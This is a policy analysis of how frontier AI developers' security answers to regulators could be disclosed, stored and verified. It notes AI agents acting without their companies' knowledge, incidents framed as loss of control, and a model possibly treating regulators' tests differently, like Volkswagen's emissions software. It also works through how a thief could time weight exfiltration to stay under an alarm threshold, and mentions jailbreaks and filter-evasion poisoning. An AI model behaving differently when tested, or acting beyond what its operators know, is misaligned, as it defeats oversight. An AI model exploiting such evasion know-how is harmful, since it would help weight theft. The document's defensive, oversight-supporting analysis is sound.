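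The competitor now knows that the developer trained the model on about 40 trillion tokens, although neither answer mentioned the amount of data.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this standard, a developer can safely disclose that it encrypts its weights with 256-bit keys. There are about 10^77 possible keys, so a thief who knows the method still has no practical chance of guessing the right one. If a developer says it cannot safely describe even the general design of its security, officials have reason to worry that its protection depends on attackers' ignorance.

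Kerckhoffs's principle covers the design of a system, though, and much of a detailed answer concerns other things. It does not make it safe to publish keys, unfixed faults or the names of staff. Suppose that 12 of a company's 3,000 employees can copy the master weights. A spy who picks an employee at random to bribe or deceive has a 0.4 per cent chance of choosing one of the 12. If he has their names, he can approach one of them directly. An official needs only the number to judge how widely the company grants access. Replacing 12 senior engineers after their names leaked would be much harder than replacing a stolen key.

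The principle is also a design assumption and doesn't cover what owners should publish. A developer can build its defences assuming that attackers know the design and still withhold details that would make their work easier. For officials, the principle is most useful for testing a particular omission. They can ask whether the control would still work if an attacker had read the missing sentence. If it would, security is a poor reason for leaving the sentence out.

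### When disclosure helps defenders more

Peter Swire, a US law professor and former White House privacy adviser, tried to explain in 2004 why computer experts and soldiers give opposite advice about secrecy. Computer experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In his model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, the answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Applied to developers' answers, his four cases might look like this:

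| Helps attackers | Helps defenders | Swire's name for the case | Example from a developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | A lot | Open source | The design of a system for checking checkpoint hashes, which outside experts could improve |
| A lot | Little | Military | The location of the servers that hold the weights |
| A lot | A lot | Information sharing | An open flaw in software that several developers use |
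| Little | Little | Public domain | A statement that the company encrypts its weights |

A regulator does not fully fit this model because it does not run the developer's defences and can improve them only by getting the developer to act. Before asking for a sensitive detail, officials should therefore consider how having it would change what they do. Learning a server's exact address might change nothing, but they could press for changes if they learned that nobody had tested the server's protection.

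Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) also distinguishes first attacks from repeated ones, comparing a hidden pit with a hidden camera. A trespasser may fall into the pit once, but he and his friends will avoid it afterwards. He can walk past the camera many times without learning that it is there, so secrecy protects the camera for much longer. Swire's later model includes a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure*, 2004).

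Anyone with an account can easily make many attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, so keeping secret how the safeguards respond helps only briefly. An intruder in the network that holds the model weights may get only one chance before the security team detects them and shuts them out. Secrecy about that network is therefore more valuable, especially secrecy about how the team monitors it.

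Aitel (2004), a security specialist writing on the Full Disclosure mailing list, objected that attackers can run any program as often as they need. Swire replied that they cannot always do so when the program is on someone else's system. A thief cannot practise freely on a frontier developer's network, but if he learns which firewall and version the developer uses, he may be able to buy one and practise at home. Naming products in an answer can therefore help an attacker rehearse before his first attempt.

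Kolt and colleagues treat much of this information as especially sensitive. Under their reporting proposal, developers would tell only governments which software components they use, which known vulnerabilities those components have, and where their training data centres are. But other developers and independent experts would receive the results of penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. If the testers found a way in that the developer hasn't fixed, their results could help a thief at least as much as a known flaw in a component. It would be better to sort this information by whether the developer has fixed the weakness and how precisely the answer describes it, not by subject alone.

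### Why AI findings may be harder to repair

Swire's argument for openness works best when disclosure leads to a repair. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed the assumption that it does from software security without checking whether it held. In software, a programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so disclosure tells them less than it seems to.

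AI misuse often exploits human habits instead of faulty code. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change this. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, leaving aside other benefits such as scientific progress.

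Model weights are stored on ordinary computers, so a developer can usually fix a flaw in their protection before describing it to a government. Hardware is an exception. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. A flaw in the processors that run a model could be similarly slow to fix, so the developer would have reason to keep the details secret for longer.

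Red-team results range from weaknesses that a developer can fix to information that nobody can take back once it is disclosed. If testers find a jailbreak, the developer can change the safeguards on its own servers, though the jailbreak may still work on models that people have already downloaded. If a model correctly explains how to make a dangerous virus more transmissible, there may be no vaccine or other defence ready. Officials generally need to know only that the model gave the explanation and how experts graded it.

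Descriptions of defences can also help attackers. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced the fake news generator Grover, found that articles that had slipped past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many of them. Someone with a copy of a developer's data filter could poison training data in the same way, by discarding every document the filter caught and planting only the rest. Officials could judge how well a filter worked from the number of harmless test documents it caught, without giving an attacker the means to practise against it.

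Shevlane and Dafoe think that publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. For a description of a developer's network, these might be organised criminals. Amateurs could not use the description, and the best intelligence services might obtain the same information without it. But the description would save even those services time, and they are not the only threat, so a developer cannot dismiss the risk by saying that foreign spies already know.

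Withholding information may also only delay its discovery by others. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model, fearing people would use them to produce convincing fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Their success shows that skilled people could reproduce the model, but not that every would-be propagandist could. The same reasoning does not apply to a list of key holders, because outsiders cannot work it out through similar research.

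### One control at four levels of detail

Suppose a developer has a one-terabyte model and limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold it. The developer could describe this control in increasing detail:

| Level of detail | Example answer | What a regulator gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "We limit outbound data from servers that hold weights." | A subject for follow-up questions | Almost nothing, because he would expect a limit |
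| Purpose | "An intruder should need at least 30 days to remove a full copy." | A claim to test, and a way to notice what it omits, such as drives that someone carries out | A reason to look for another route |
| Tested strength | "An outside team removed 3 per cent of a dummy file in four days before we caught it. It found one way round the limit, which we have closed." | Evidence that the control works and that the company repairs faults | A rough idea of how long he could stay hidden |
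| Settings and location | "At our Ohio site, 40 connections run at 1 megabit a second each. An alarm sounds if more than 2 gigabytes leave in an hour." | The means to check the company's calculations | The place to attack, and the speed at which he can avoid the alarm |

The first answer is safe to give but nearly useless to officials. Anthropic's public statement about restricting bandwidth gives about this much detail. With the second answer, officials can ask whether the 30 days still apply if a thief controls several servers.

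The third level gives a regulator the most useful information for the least risk. At the test team's pace, removing the whole file would have taken about 133 days (4 ÷ 0.03), and the company caught the team on the fourth day. An attacker who read this would learn that they had to avoid detection for much longer or find a faster route, which might deter them. The risk is greater if the way around the limit still works, so the developer should then report that a serious fault exists and when it expects to fix it, but leave out the route.

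At the fourth level, the attacker gains a great deal. The 40 connections can together carry 18 gigabytes an hour. An attacker who used all of that capacity without knowing about the alarm would set it off within seven minutes. One who knew the alarm's threshold could take 1.9 gigabytes an hour and finish in about 22 days, unless some other control caught him.

Hiding the alarm threshold matters more than hiding the speed limit. A thief discovers the limit when he starts sending data, as Swire's trespasser discovers the pit, but he may not learn about the alarm until the security team responds. A company that has to disclose the threshold can change it afterwards, as Swire's defender fills in old pits and digs new ones.

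The fourth level also helps the regulator, which can see that 22 days falls short of the promised 30. It could have learned this by asking only for the shortest time in which a full copy could leave without setting off an alarm. The developer would have had to calculate the answer and might have noticed its mistake. Even the answer "22 days" needs protection, since a thief who also knew the file's size could use it to work out the alarm threshold. Officials should therefore ask for exact settings only when they intend to check them against the machines.

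### The SEC's cyber-disclosure rule

Public companies in the United States have had a similar argument with the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In March 2022, the SEC proposed requiring them to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, compared losing millions of files to losing a factory in a fire, according to Cooley PubCo (2023).

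In its final rule, the SEC (2023) summarised objections to the proposed report, which would have included whether data had been stolen and whether the company had repaired the damage. Some commenters warned that a report filed during an attack would alert the intruder. Others expected new attackers to exploit the same weakness at the reporting company or at others that used the same supplier. Some thought the reports would be detailed enough to help attackers plan. One feared that companies would share less information about threats with one another, in case someone later used it to question what they had told investors.

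The SEC adopted a narrower rule on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two (Gibson Dunn, 2023). Companies must describe the material aspects of an incident's nature, scope, timing and impact, but they no longer have to report whether they have repaired the damage. They may also leave out specific or technical information about their planned response, systems or possible vulnerabilities "in such detail as would impede the registrant's response or remediation" (quoted in CCH, 2023). The SEC had already explained in its proposal that it did not want such details, and it wrote this into the final rule.

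Hester Peirce, one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, argued in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers* (2023) that criminals could use the descriptions of cyber risk management that the rule also requires to decide which companies to target and how. She also thought that an intruder could learn from incident reports when the company had noticed him, what it knew and how much ransom it might pay, and that later updates would let him follow the company's progress.

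Peirce's objection to the incident reports is stronger than her objection to the descriptions of risk management. A hacker learns little from reading that a committee receives regular briefings on cyber risk, but an intruder who is still inside a network benefits from learning that the company has found him. Companies may omit technical detail, but this does not fully solve the problem, because even "we discovered an intrusion on Monday" would alert him. A company can delay its report for an initial 30 days only if the attorney general finds that disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Peirce doubted that companies could obtain this finding within four days.

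The same fear about ransom demands came up again as the rule took effect. SecurityWeek's *SEC Shares Important Clarifications as New Cyber Incident Disclosure Rules* reports that Erik Gerding, who led the SEC division responsible for company disclosures, responded by pointing to the final rule's narrower wording. In April 2025, Peirce urged the SEC to reassess how it applied the rule. According to Baker Botts' *SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce Raises Concerns Over Cyber Disclosure Rules*, she worried that companies might have to report a breach before they had fully assessed it.

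Four months later, consumer and privacy groups wrote to the SEC to oppose any move to amend the rule. The Consumer Federation of America's *Letter in Opposition to Rulemaking to Amend the SEC’s Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025) gives their view that, after 18 months, the reports were providing investors with relevant information. The groups were arguing that the rule is useful, which doesn't show that criminals never used the reports.

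The SEC's experience transfers only partly to AI developers, because investors need public reports, while a regulator can often ask in confidence. But under the SEC's final wording, companies report the effects of a breach and can withhold details that would get in the way of repairing it, a distinction that would work in either setting.

### Commercial reasons for secrecy

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, treat the danger of malicious actors intercepting a report as a problem for the whole reporting system. They discuss it separately from their four reasons why a developer might hesitate to report: competitors could obtain its trade secrets, its reputation could suffer, it could face lawsuits, and its rivals might not report in return.

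A company can have several of these motives at once, but outsiders see only the one it gives. Swire argued that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about how their systems work than is best for society. Government agencies have a similar incentive because they do not face competition. He later analysed the security and competitive motives for secrecy separately, in work summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Officials should also consider these two motives separately when they read a developer's answer.

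Officials can ask the developer which harm each omission prevents. Security is a good reason to withhold details of an open route to the weights, but a poor reason to withhold how many times red-teamers tried to get past a safeguard. If a developer's training methods are a trade secret, it should say so, since officials may be able to protect its commercial interests and still get the information.

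Developers' publications also show what they consider safe to disclose. OpenAI, for example, has described weaknesses that its models found in the barriers around its training environment. Other developers would now find it hard to argue that disclosing any failed test at all is too dangerous. They could still argue that a particular fault was still unfixed or a description too precise.

Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose test results might discourage developers from testing thoroughly, which would leave everyone, including the government, knowing less. Officials could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by treating a serious finding that the developer has fixed more favourably than an untested claim that everything is secure.

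### Evidence that disclosures cause attacks

There is little direct evidence that detailed disclosures have caused attacks, and no known attack on a frontier developer appears to have started with the developer's answer to a government. Swire's model and the framework by Shevlane and Dafoe explain how disclosure could help an attacker, but neither measures how often it does. Peirce pointed out in her dissent that the SEC could not quantify the cost of any added vulnerability.

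Such evidence would be hard to collect even if attacks had followed, because victims seldom know what an intruder read beforehand. Comparing companies that file incident reports with those that do not would be misleading, because the companies that file have already suffered a breach and might be attacked again for the same reasons, whether or not anyone read their reports.

Sharing information might even deter some attackers. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* describes a paper in which Schechter and Michael Smith of Harvard argued that attackers who exploit flaws in widely used software would avoid companies known to share attack data. Such attackers want to use a flaw against many targets, and a company that reports the attack could prevent that. The argument is theoretical, and it is weaker for a frontier developer because a thief might be willing to lose a valuable technique to get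 the weights of a leading model.

The lack of known cases also offers only limited reassurance, because few officials appear to have received answers as detailed as the fourth level in the example. If companies have mostly given general answers, those answers are not evidence of what would happen if precise settings leaked. The danger is easiest to demonstrate for unrepaired faults, names and alarm thresholds, because an attacker could use them immediately. It is hardest to demonstrate for a control's purpose or a test's result after the developer has repaired the faults, and officials learn a good deal from both.

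## How governments keep the answers confidential

BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register and asked for advice on storing it, but the only arrangement it proposed was an email address for the quarterly notices. It would set the form of the detailed answers later, in instructions to each company, so commenters could not tell how it meant to receive or store the most sensitive material.

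Anyone who included business secrets in a comment to BIS also had to supply a public version. BIS encouraged them to scan a paper copy of that version, because text blacked out on a computer can remain readable.

### Advice to BIS on storage

SIIA (2024) warned against email. People often encrypt an attachment and send the password in a second message, so an intruder who gets into the inbox has both. SIIA wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated environment with careful access controls and limits on outbound data. It suggested drawing on the portal that software suppliers use to vouch for their security to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CCIA (2024) also wanted something safer than email and asked BIS to set out its security protocols in the rule. The Center for AI Policy proposed an encrypted file-sharing platform. This would protect files in transit and in storage, but officials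 have to decrypt files to read them, so their computers would need protection too.

The two trade associations asked BIS to collect as little as possible. SIIA wanted it to request only records narrowly tailored to national defence. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted the reports to be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

MIRI (2024), a research non-profit in Berkeley, agreed that the information needed careful protection but warned BIS not to use its sensitivity as a reason to accept insufficient reporting. It proposed three tiers of confidentiality:

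- The highest would cover "algorithmic secrets" (insights that could, for example, make AI systems learn much faster), and probably the locations of model weights and details of cybersecurity.
- The middle tier would cover material such as evaluation results, which BIS could share with specific agencies or trusted partners.
- The lowest would cover general information that poses minimal risk if it gets out.

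These tiers sort information mostly by subject, so BIS would have had to make exceptions, such as for an evaluation result that includes a working jailbreak.

MIRI also suggested that BIS ask for information that would need the strongest protection, including the chips in each computing cluster, how developers divide sensitive information among their teams, and details of employees who had recently left, especially those who had seen sensitive information. A spy could use the details of former employees to find people to recruit. MIRI recognised that a leak would be a serious liability for the data centres concerned.

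Another commenter, the think tank IAPS, wanted BIS to share the information more widely. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended clear criteria for passing safety and security information to other bodies. BIS could tag groups of reports for particular recipients over a set period, or become a clearing house that sorts reports before sending them on. Palisade Research wanted developers' employees to be able to write to the same BIS email address if they thought their company's reports were misleading. BIS would then have had to keep some information from the developers as well, and an ordinary email account does little to hide the sender's identity.

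### What the law promises

| Law | What it protects | Who may still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Information that the president deems confidential, or for which the supplier requests confidentiality | Anyone, if the president finds that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence |
| US Freedom of Information Act | Classified information, information that another statute protects, and confidential business information | Congress, because the exemptions apply only to requests from the public |
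| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security | Authorities that apply the Act, and foreign regulators with a confidentiality agreement |
| California's SB 53 | Redacted passages in public documents; confidential filings with the state | For filings, the state office, which may pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government |
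| New York's RAISE Act | Redacted passages in the public framework | State officials on request, in the version that the legislature first passed |

Because BIS had promised confidentiality for everything it received, companies would not have had to request protection for each answer. An official who deliberately breaks the confidentiality rule can face up to a year in prison. The weakness of section 705(d) is the president's exception. The exception could be useful if, for example, the government had to warn the public about a flaw that attackers were exploiting. But the subsection does not require the president to notify the company or hear its objections first, and courts seldom question a president's judgment on national defence. A developer in a public quarrel with the administration, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon, would have reason to worry about the exception.

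It is also unclear whether "disclosed" in section 705(d) covers one agency passing an answer to another. BIS conducts its industry surveys at the request of agencies such as the Defense Department and NASA, so it presumably considers some sharing within government normal.

The trade associations' request for a freedom-of-information exemption was partly unnecessary. BIS could not have created a new exemption by regulation, but companies already had two good arguments that existing exemptions covered their information. First, section 705(d) probably counts as a statute that protects the information. Second, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the exemption for business information applies at least when the owner keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. A written promise of confidentiality in the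 rule would therefore have strengthened the second argument.

Article 78 of the AI Act already contains some of what the associations wanted from BIS. The Commission may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it as soon as it no longer needs it. Article 78 does not define "adequate". Articles 53 and 55 extend this protection to developers' documentation.

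The public can also request documents from the Commission under a separate EU law. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. This override does not apply if disclosure would undermine public security. A developer should therefore state whether disclosing each sensitive passage would harm its commercial interests, public security or both.

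Article 78 does not necessarily keep the request itself secret. The Commission did not publicly name the companies that received its safety questions in August 2026, according to Mondaq, but by October Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of binding requests.

Under SB 53, a company decides what to redact from its published framework and model reports. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official automatically receives that text, so the attorney general would presumably have to demand it in an investigation. Incident reports and other confidential filings are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict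 summaries about companies' internal use of their models to staff who need them.

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 gave officials more access. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could request a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. That would have let them check whether a company was claiming trade secrecy to hide a weak control. It is uncertain whether this right survived Hochul's amendments.

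### The intrusion into the chemical-security system

Legal protection deters officials from leaking the answers, but it does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. In *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the law firm Hinckley Allen asked how the government would protect developers' data from China after the attacks by the hacking groups Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon. If the government keeps the answers in one place, a spy could break in once and learn how several frontier developers protect their models, instead of having to investigate each developer separately.

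An intrusion in January 2024 provides a partial test of this objection. CISA ran the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system in which plants with dangerous chemicals reported what they held and how they guarded it. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists what the intruder might have been able to read. Most of it resembles something a government might ask an AI developer for:

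| Document in the system | What it could contain | Closest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial survey | The plant's address; the amount and storage of each chemical | A list of models and where their weights are |
| Vulnerability assessment | Security features, their locations and possible weaknesses | Results of simulated thefts |
| Site security plan | Types of locks, alarms and cybersecurity controls | Measures that protect training and weights |
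| Personnel records | Names, birth dates and sometimes passport numbers, for terrorism checks | A list of people who can copy the weights |

The intruder got in through Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that gives staff remote access to a network. They installed a program for running commands and accessed it several times over two days. On 19 January, four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's products. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, later told Senator Chuck Grassley that the agency had quickly followed its own order.

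Nobody has confirmed that the intruder took anything. CISA said it had found no evidence of data leaving the system or of access beyond the Ivanti device. It also said that it had encrypted all the information and that the type of access the intruder had could not have revealed the keys.

A notice to Congress from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was less reassuring. Grassley (2025) attached it to a letter demanding more information. According to the notice, the system was so antiquated that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Investigators had also found copies of the encryption keys inside the system, although CISA reported that the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder. The department wrote the notice in April 2024, before finishing its forensic work, but Easterly still used it to answer Grassley's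 questions in August.

CISA took the system offline and isolated it. A spokesperson quoted in BeyondMachines' *CISA reports a breach of their Chemical Security Assessment Tool* (2024) said the agency was also speeding up the removal of its Ivanti devices. The agency offered identity protection to people whose records were in the system, but it does not appear to have announced a new way of storing such filings. The Record first revealed the incident in March (*CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*). CISA (2024) dated its letter to the plants 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion. A developer in the same position would not have known during those months that an intruder might have a description of its defences.

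The case shows that even a specialist security agency can lose control of the gateway to its most sensitive files and be unable to establish what happened next. Attackers, including Chinese state actors, were exploiting Ivanti's flaws widely at the time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chemical Facilities Warned of Possible Data Exfiltration Following CISA Breach*. The department had not identified the intruder by April 2024, and the intruder may have broken in without knowing what the system held. A store of AI developers' answers would be exposed to untargeted break-ins as well as to deliberate attempts at theft.

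The department marked every page of its notice to Congress "for official use only", but anyone can now read the notice as an attachment to Grassley's letter.

### The Bonta case

A state's poor record of keeping secrets can also count against it in court. California used to require charities that raised money there to give the attorney general, in confidence, the names and addresses of their largest donors. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which later asked BIS to withdraw its AI rule, challenged the requirement, and the US Supreme Court struck it down 6–3 in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021).

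During the litigation, the foundation found nearly 2,000 of the confidential donor lists on the attorney general's public website. One of its expert witnesses discovered that he could open hundreds of thousands of other confidential documents there by changing a digit in the web address. These failures gave donors good reason to doubt the state's promise of confidentiality and to fear exposure.

California lost less because of the leaks than because it collected lists from tens of thousands of charities every year and rarely used them in its investigations, even though it could have asked for a particular list as needed. Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that a promise of confidentiality may reduce the burden of disclosure but does not eliminate it.

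Only part of this reasoning applies to AI developers. The court was protecting people's freedom to associate with others, which exposure can endanger if a cause is unpopular. A company has no comparable right to conceal where it keeps its model weights. Courts usually uphold an agency's demand for business information if the agency has the authority to make it and the demand is relevant and reasonably specific. BIS also expected to question at most 15 companies and follow up with each, whereas the court's case involved 60,000 filings, nearly all of which were ignored. A developer could have used the court's reasoning more convincingly if BIS had left the reports unread.

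A developer would have a better constitutional argument against questions that require it to give opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess in writing how their products might harm children, because it probably violated freedom of speech. A developer might make the same argument against a demand for its views on catastrophic risk, but could hardly make it against a demand for the number of people who can copy its weights.

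The leaks matter more in practice, because a company that expects its answer to leak from an agency has a reason to put less in it, whatever the courts decide.

### Ways to limit the damage, and what they cost

An agency can limit what a breach exposes by not collecting some details, such as the names of the employees who can copy the weights. But officials cannot always predict which details they will need. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the 506,191 people in its personnel records, so after the intrusion it could not warn them directly and had to ask the plants to do so voluntarily. Asking for less can also lead officials to miss a problem they had not thought to ask about.

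Splitting the answers among agencies limits how much a thief can take from any one of them. Suppose each agency has a 5 per cent chance per year of losing everything it holds. If one agency holds all the answers, that is also the chance of losing them all. If four agencies hold a quarter each and the risks are independent:

- The chance that at least one loses its share is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 per cent.
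- The chance that all four lose theirs in the same year is 0.05^4, or about 1 in 160,000.

Splitting the answers among agencies would make losses smaller but more frequent, and the average amount lost per year would be the same. Splitting therefore helps most when the parts are worth much less separately, for instance if one agency knows where the weights are and another knows what triggers the alarm. The agencies' risks may not be independent, because agencies often buy the same products. CISA's January order about Ivanti, for example, went to agencies across the federal government. Splitting also means that no official sees all the answers. One agency might learn that a model is very good at hacking while another learns that its weights are badly protected.

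Classified networks are separate from the internet, so they would have been much harder to reach through a flaw like Ivanti's. But officials and company staff need security clearances to use them. Clearances take time to obtain, and the foreign researchers whom many developers employ generally cannot get them. State regulators have few cleared staff, and sharing a classified answer with the European Commission would require special arrangements. People with clearances can also leak what they read. In 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who held a clearance, for posting classified documents in an online chat group.

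Officials could instead read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises and leave without a copy. Article 78 already has a similar rule for police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own high-risk AI systems. The technical documentation stays on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right clearance may see it or a copy. For a frontier developer, this approach would suit exact settings such as alarm thresholds. It would be less suitable for most other questions, because officials would have to travel, could not compare two companies' answers side by side, and would have to rely on their notes afterwards. The company could also see which pages interested them. If the Commission wanted to fine a developer for a misleading answer, it would need a copy as evidence.

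Deletion dates limit how much a thief can find. Fifteen companies that report every quarter would produce 300 sets of answers in five years. If BIS deleted each set after two years, it would never hold more than about 120. CISA had no firm date for deleting the security plans it held from chemical plants. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* reports that the programme behind them expired in July 2023, yet CISA still held the plans at the time of the intrusion about six months later. Deleting them when the programme expired would have removed most of the danger, but the plants would have had to file everything again if Congress had revived it.

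Officials who delete old answers also can no longer spot trends or show that a company has changed its answers. To reduce this loss, they could require the company to keep the original, as SB 53 does with redacted text, and store only a hash of it themselves, which would reveal any later change. US agencies need an approved schedule before they destroy federal records, so BIS would have had to set the deletion dates in advance.

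### Different answers for different readers

Kolt and colleagues propose differential disclosure, which means deciding separately who needs each kind of information. Governments would see more than other developers and independent experts. The same approach would apply within governments. A developer might report a dangerous biological capability to a biosecurity agency and a new hacking capability to a cybersecurity agency, without sending either report to every official involved in AI.

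A report on a single event could have several versions. In one example from Kolt and colleagues, an incident report describes how someone misused a model but leaves out its architecture, training methods, data and computing power. Other developers could then watch for the same misuse without learning how to build the model.

Reports to developers and experts could also leave out the name of the company concerned, to protect its reputation. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may still be able to identify the company, for instance from the tests it used. This would happen often because there are so few frontier developers. If only one of them had recently released a model with the capability described, readers could identify it without being given its name.

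Their plan would protect reports about stolen or leaked model weights less well than other information, because an appendix on cybersecurity sends the complete reports to other developers and independent experts as well as to governments. Unlike with splitting, each recipient holds the whole report. If ten recipients each have a 5 per cent chance per year of losing it, the chance that at least one loses it in a given year is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). Other developers need a warning about the attack, but not full details of a method that attackers could still use. IAPS's clearing house could send out the warning and withhold the details, though it would need to hold every full report.

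Kolt and colleagues would give a government the unredacted names only if it had shown that it could keep information secure and that it had the competence and independence to act on it. That condition is easiest to apply when developers report voluntarily, because they can refuse to share until a government meets it. BIS's proposal would have required developers to answer within 30 days, whether or not the agency had shown that its storage was secure.

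## How regulators check whether the answers are true

A government can store a developer's answer safely without knowing whether it is true, and the developer may not know either. Companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents have done, as Virkkunen complained to ECO in November 2026, so a company could report the wrong number of incidents in good faith.

An easy first check is to compare the answer with what other authorities have found. California sued OpenAI in the same month, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This is an allegation, and Bonta may be counting events that OpenAI would not call incidents. But if OpenAI gave the Commission a much lower number, officials could ask which of the 80 it had left out and why.

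### One claim, four checks

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that only 40 named employees can copy the weights of its best model. The regulator could check this in four ways.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | A claim that no executive will vouch for | An honest mistake | Almost nothing new |
| Inspection of logs and permissions | Accounts missing from the list; copying by people who are not on it | Copies on systems that keep no logs; edited logs | Names, servers and times of transfers |
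| Outside audit | Forgotten copies; rules that staff bypass | Anything outside the agreed scope or that staff conceal | Most of the company's defences, to a whole team |
| Authorised break-in | A working route for someone who is not on the list | Routes the testers did not try | Instructions for a theft, until the company closes the route |

Requiring an executive to sign the answers helps mainly by prompting checks beforehand. An executive who faces a personal penalty for a false statement is likely to ask the security team how it arrived at a number. US law has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify company accounts in this way since 2002. The regulator should ask for the date and method of the count as well as the number, since an executive who signs only "to the best of my knowledge" may know very little.

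When officials inspect the company's records, they need to look at permissions as well as logs, because logs don't show who could copy the weights but hasn't. Suppose an executive has signed a statement that 40 employees can obtain the weights. The permissions list those 40, three administrators who can grant themselves access, and a software account that makes nightly backups. Another 25 engineers can change the backup program, so any of them could make it send a copy elsewhere. In total, 68 people could obtain the weights. The executive reported what the security team believed, but the team had counted only the people with permission in their own names.

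Officials should use software to compare every log entry with the list, because a sample can easily miss a single theft. If the log records 10,000 transfers and one was a theft, a random sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Sampling works better for common faults. If one transfer in 200 lacked approval, the same sample would have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one. Officials could run the full comparison on the company's premises and take away only the number of mismatches.

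Outside auditors can find things that aren't in the logs. They can ask engineers how they move a model between data centres, compare this with the written procedure, and search old servers for forgotten checkpoints. However, their contract limits where they can look. If the contract covers only the master copy, they may never learn that a partner company's administrators can copy a fine-tuned version.

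Suppose a developer says that only 40 people can copy its model weights. An authorised break-in could test this claim. Testers could start with the account of an ordinary employee who is not one of the 40 and try to copy a dummy file, so that they never hold the real model. The file would be the same size as the weights and stored and protected in the same way. If the testers succeed, the claim is almost certainly false, even if the developer's logs are consistent with it. If they fail, officials know only that this team found no route in the time it had. Real spies may also use methods that the testers can't, such as blackmailing one of the 40.

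### What the AI Office can check

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a developer's written answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

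The AI Office can use these powers to check red-team results by repeating a test and comparing scores. They are much less useful for checking the claim about the 40 employees, because testing the model won't show who can copy it. Article 92 does not mention inspecting premises or interviewing staff, although the Commission can do both with very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. For a frontier developer, the Commission would have to request the permission records in writing under Article 91 and trust the company to hand over all of them.

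The German trade site etailment, citing Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' statements alone. The Commission is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but did not say which models it would test. Its spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg suggests that by early December it had not yet used Article 92 over the summer's incidents.

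The Commission will have to decide where the model runs during a test. If the developer hosts it, the developer can see the Commission's questions and could treat them differently from a customer's. Volkswagen similarly fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. If the Commission hosts the model, it avoids this problem but has another copy of the weights to protect. If the developer is the host, officials could reduce the risk of special treatment by buying ordinary customer accounts under other names and comparing the answers.

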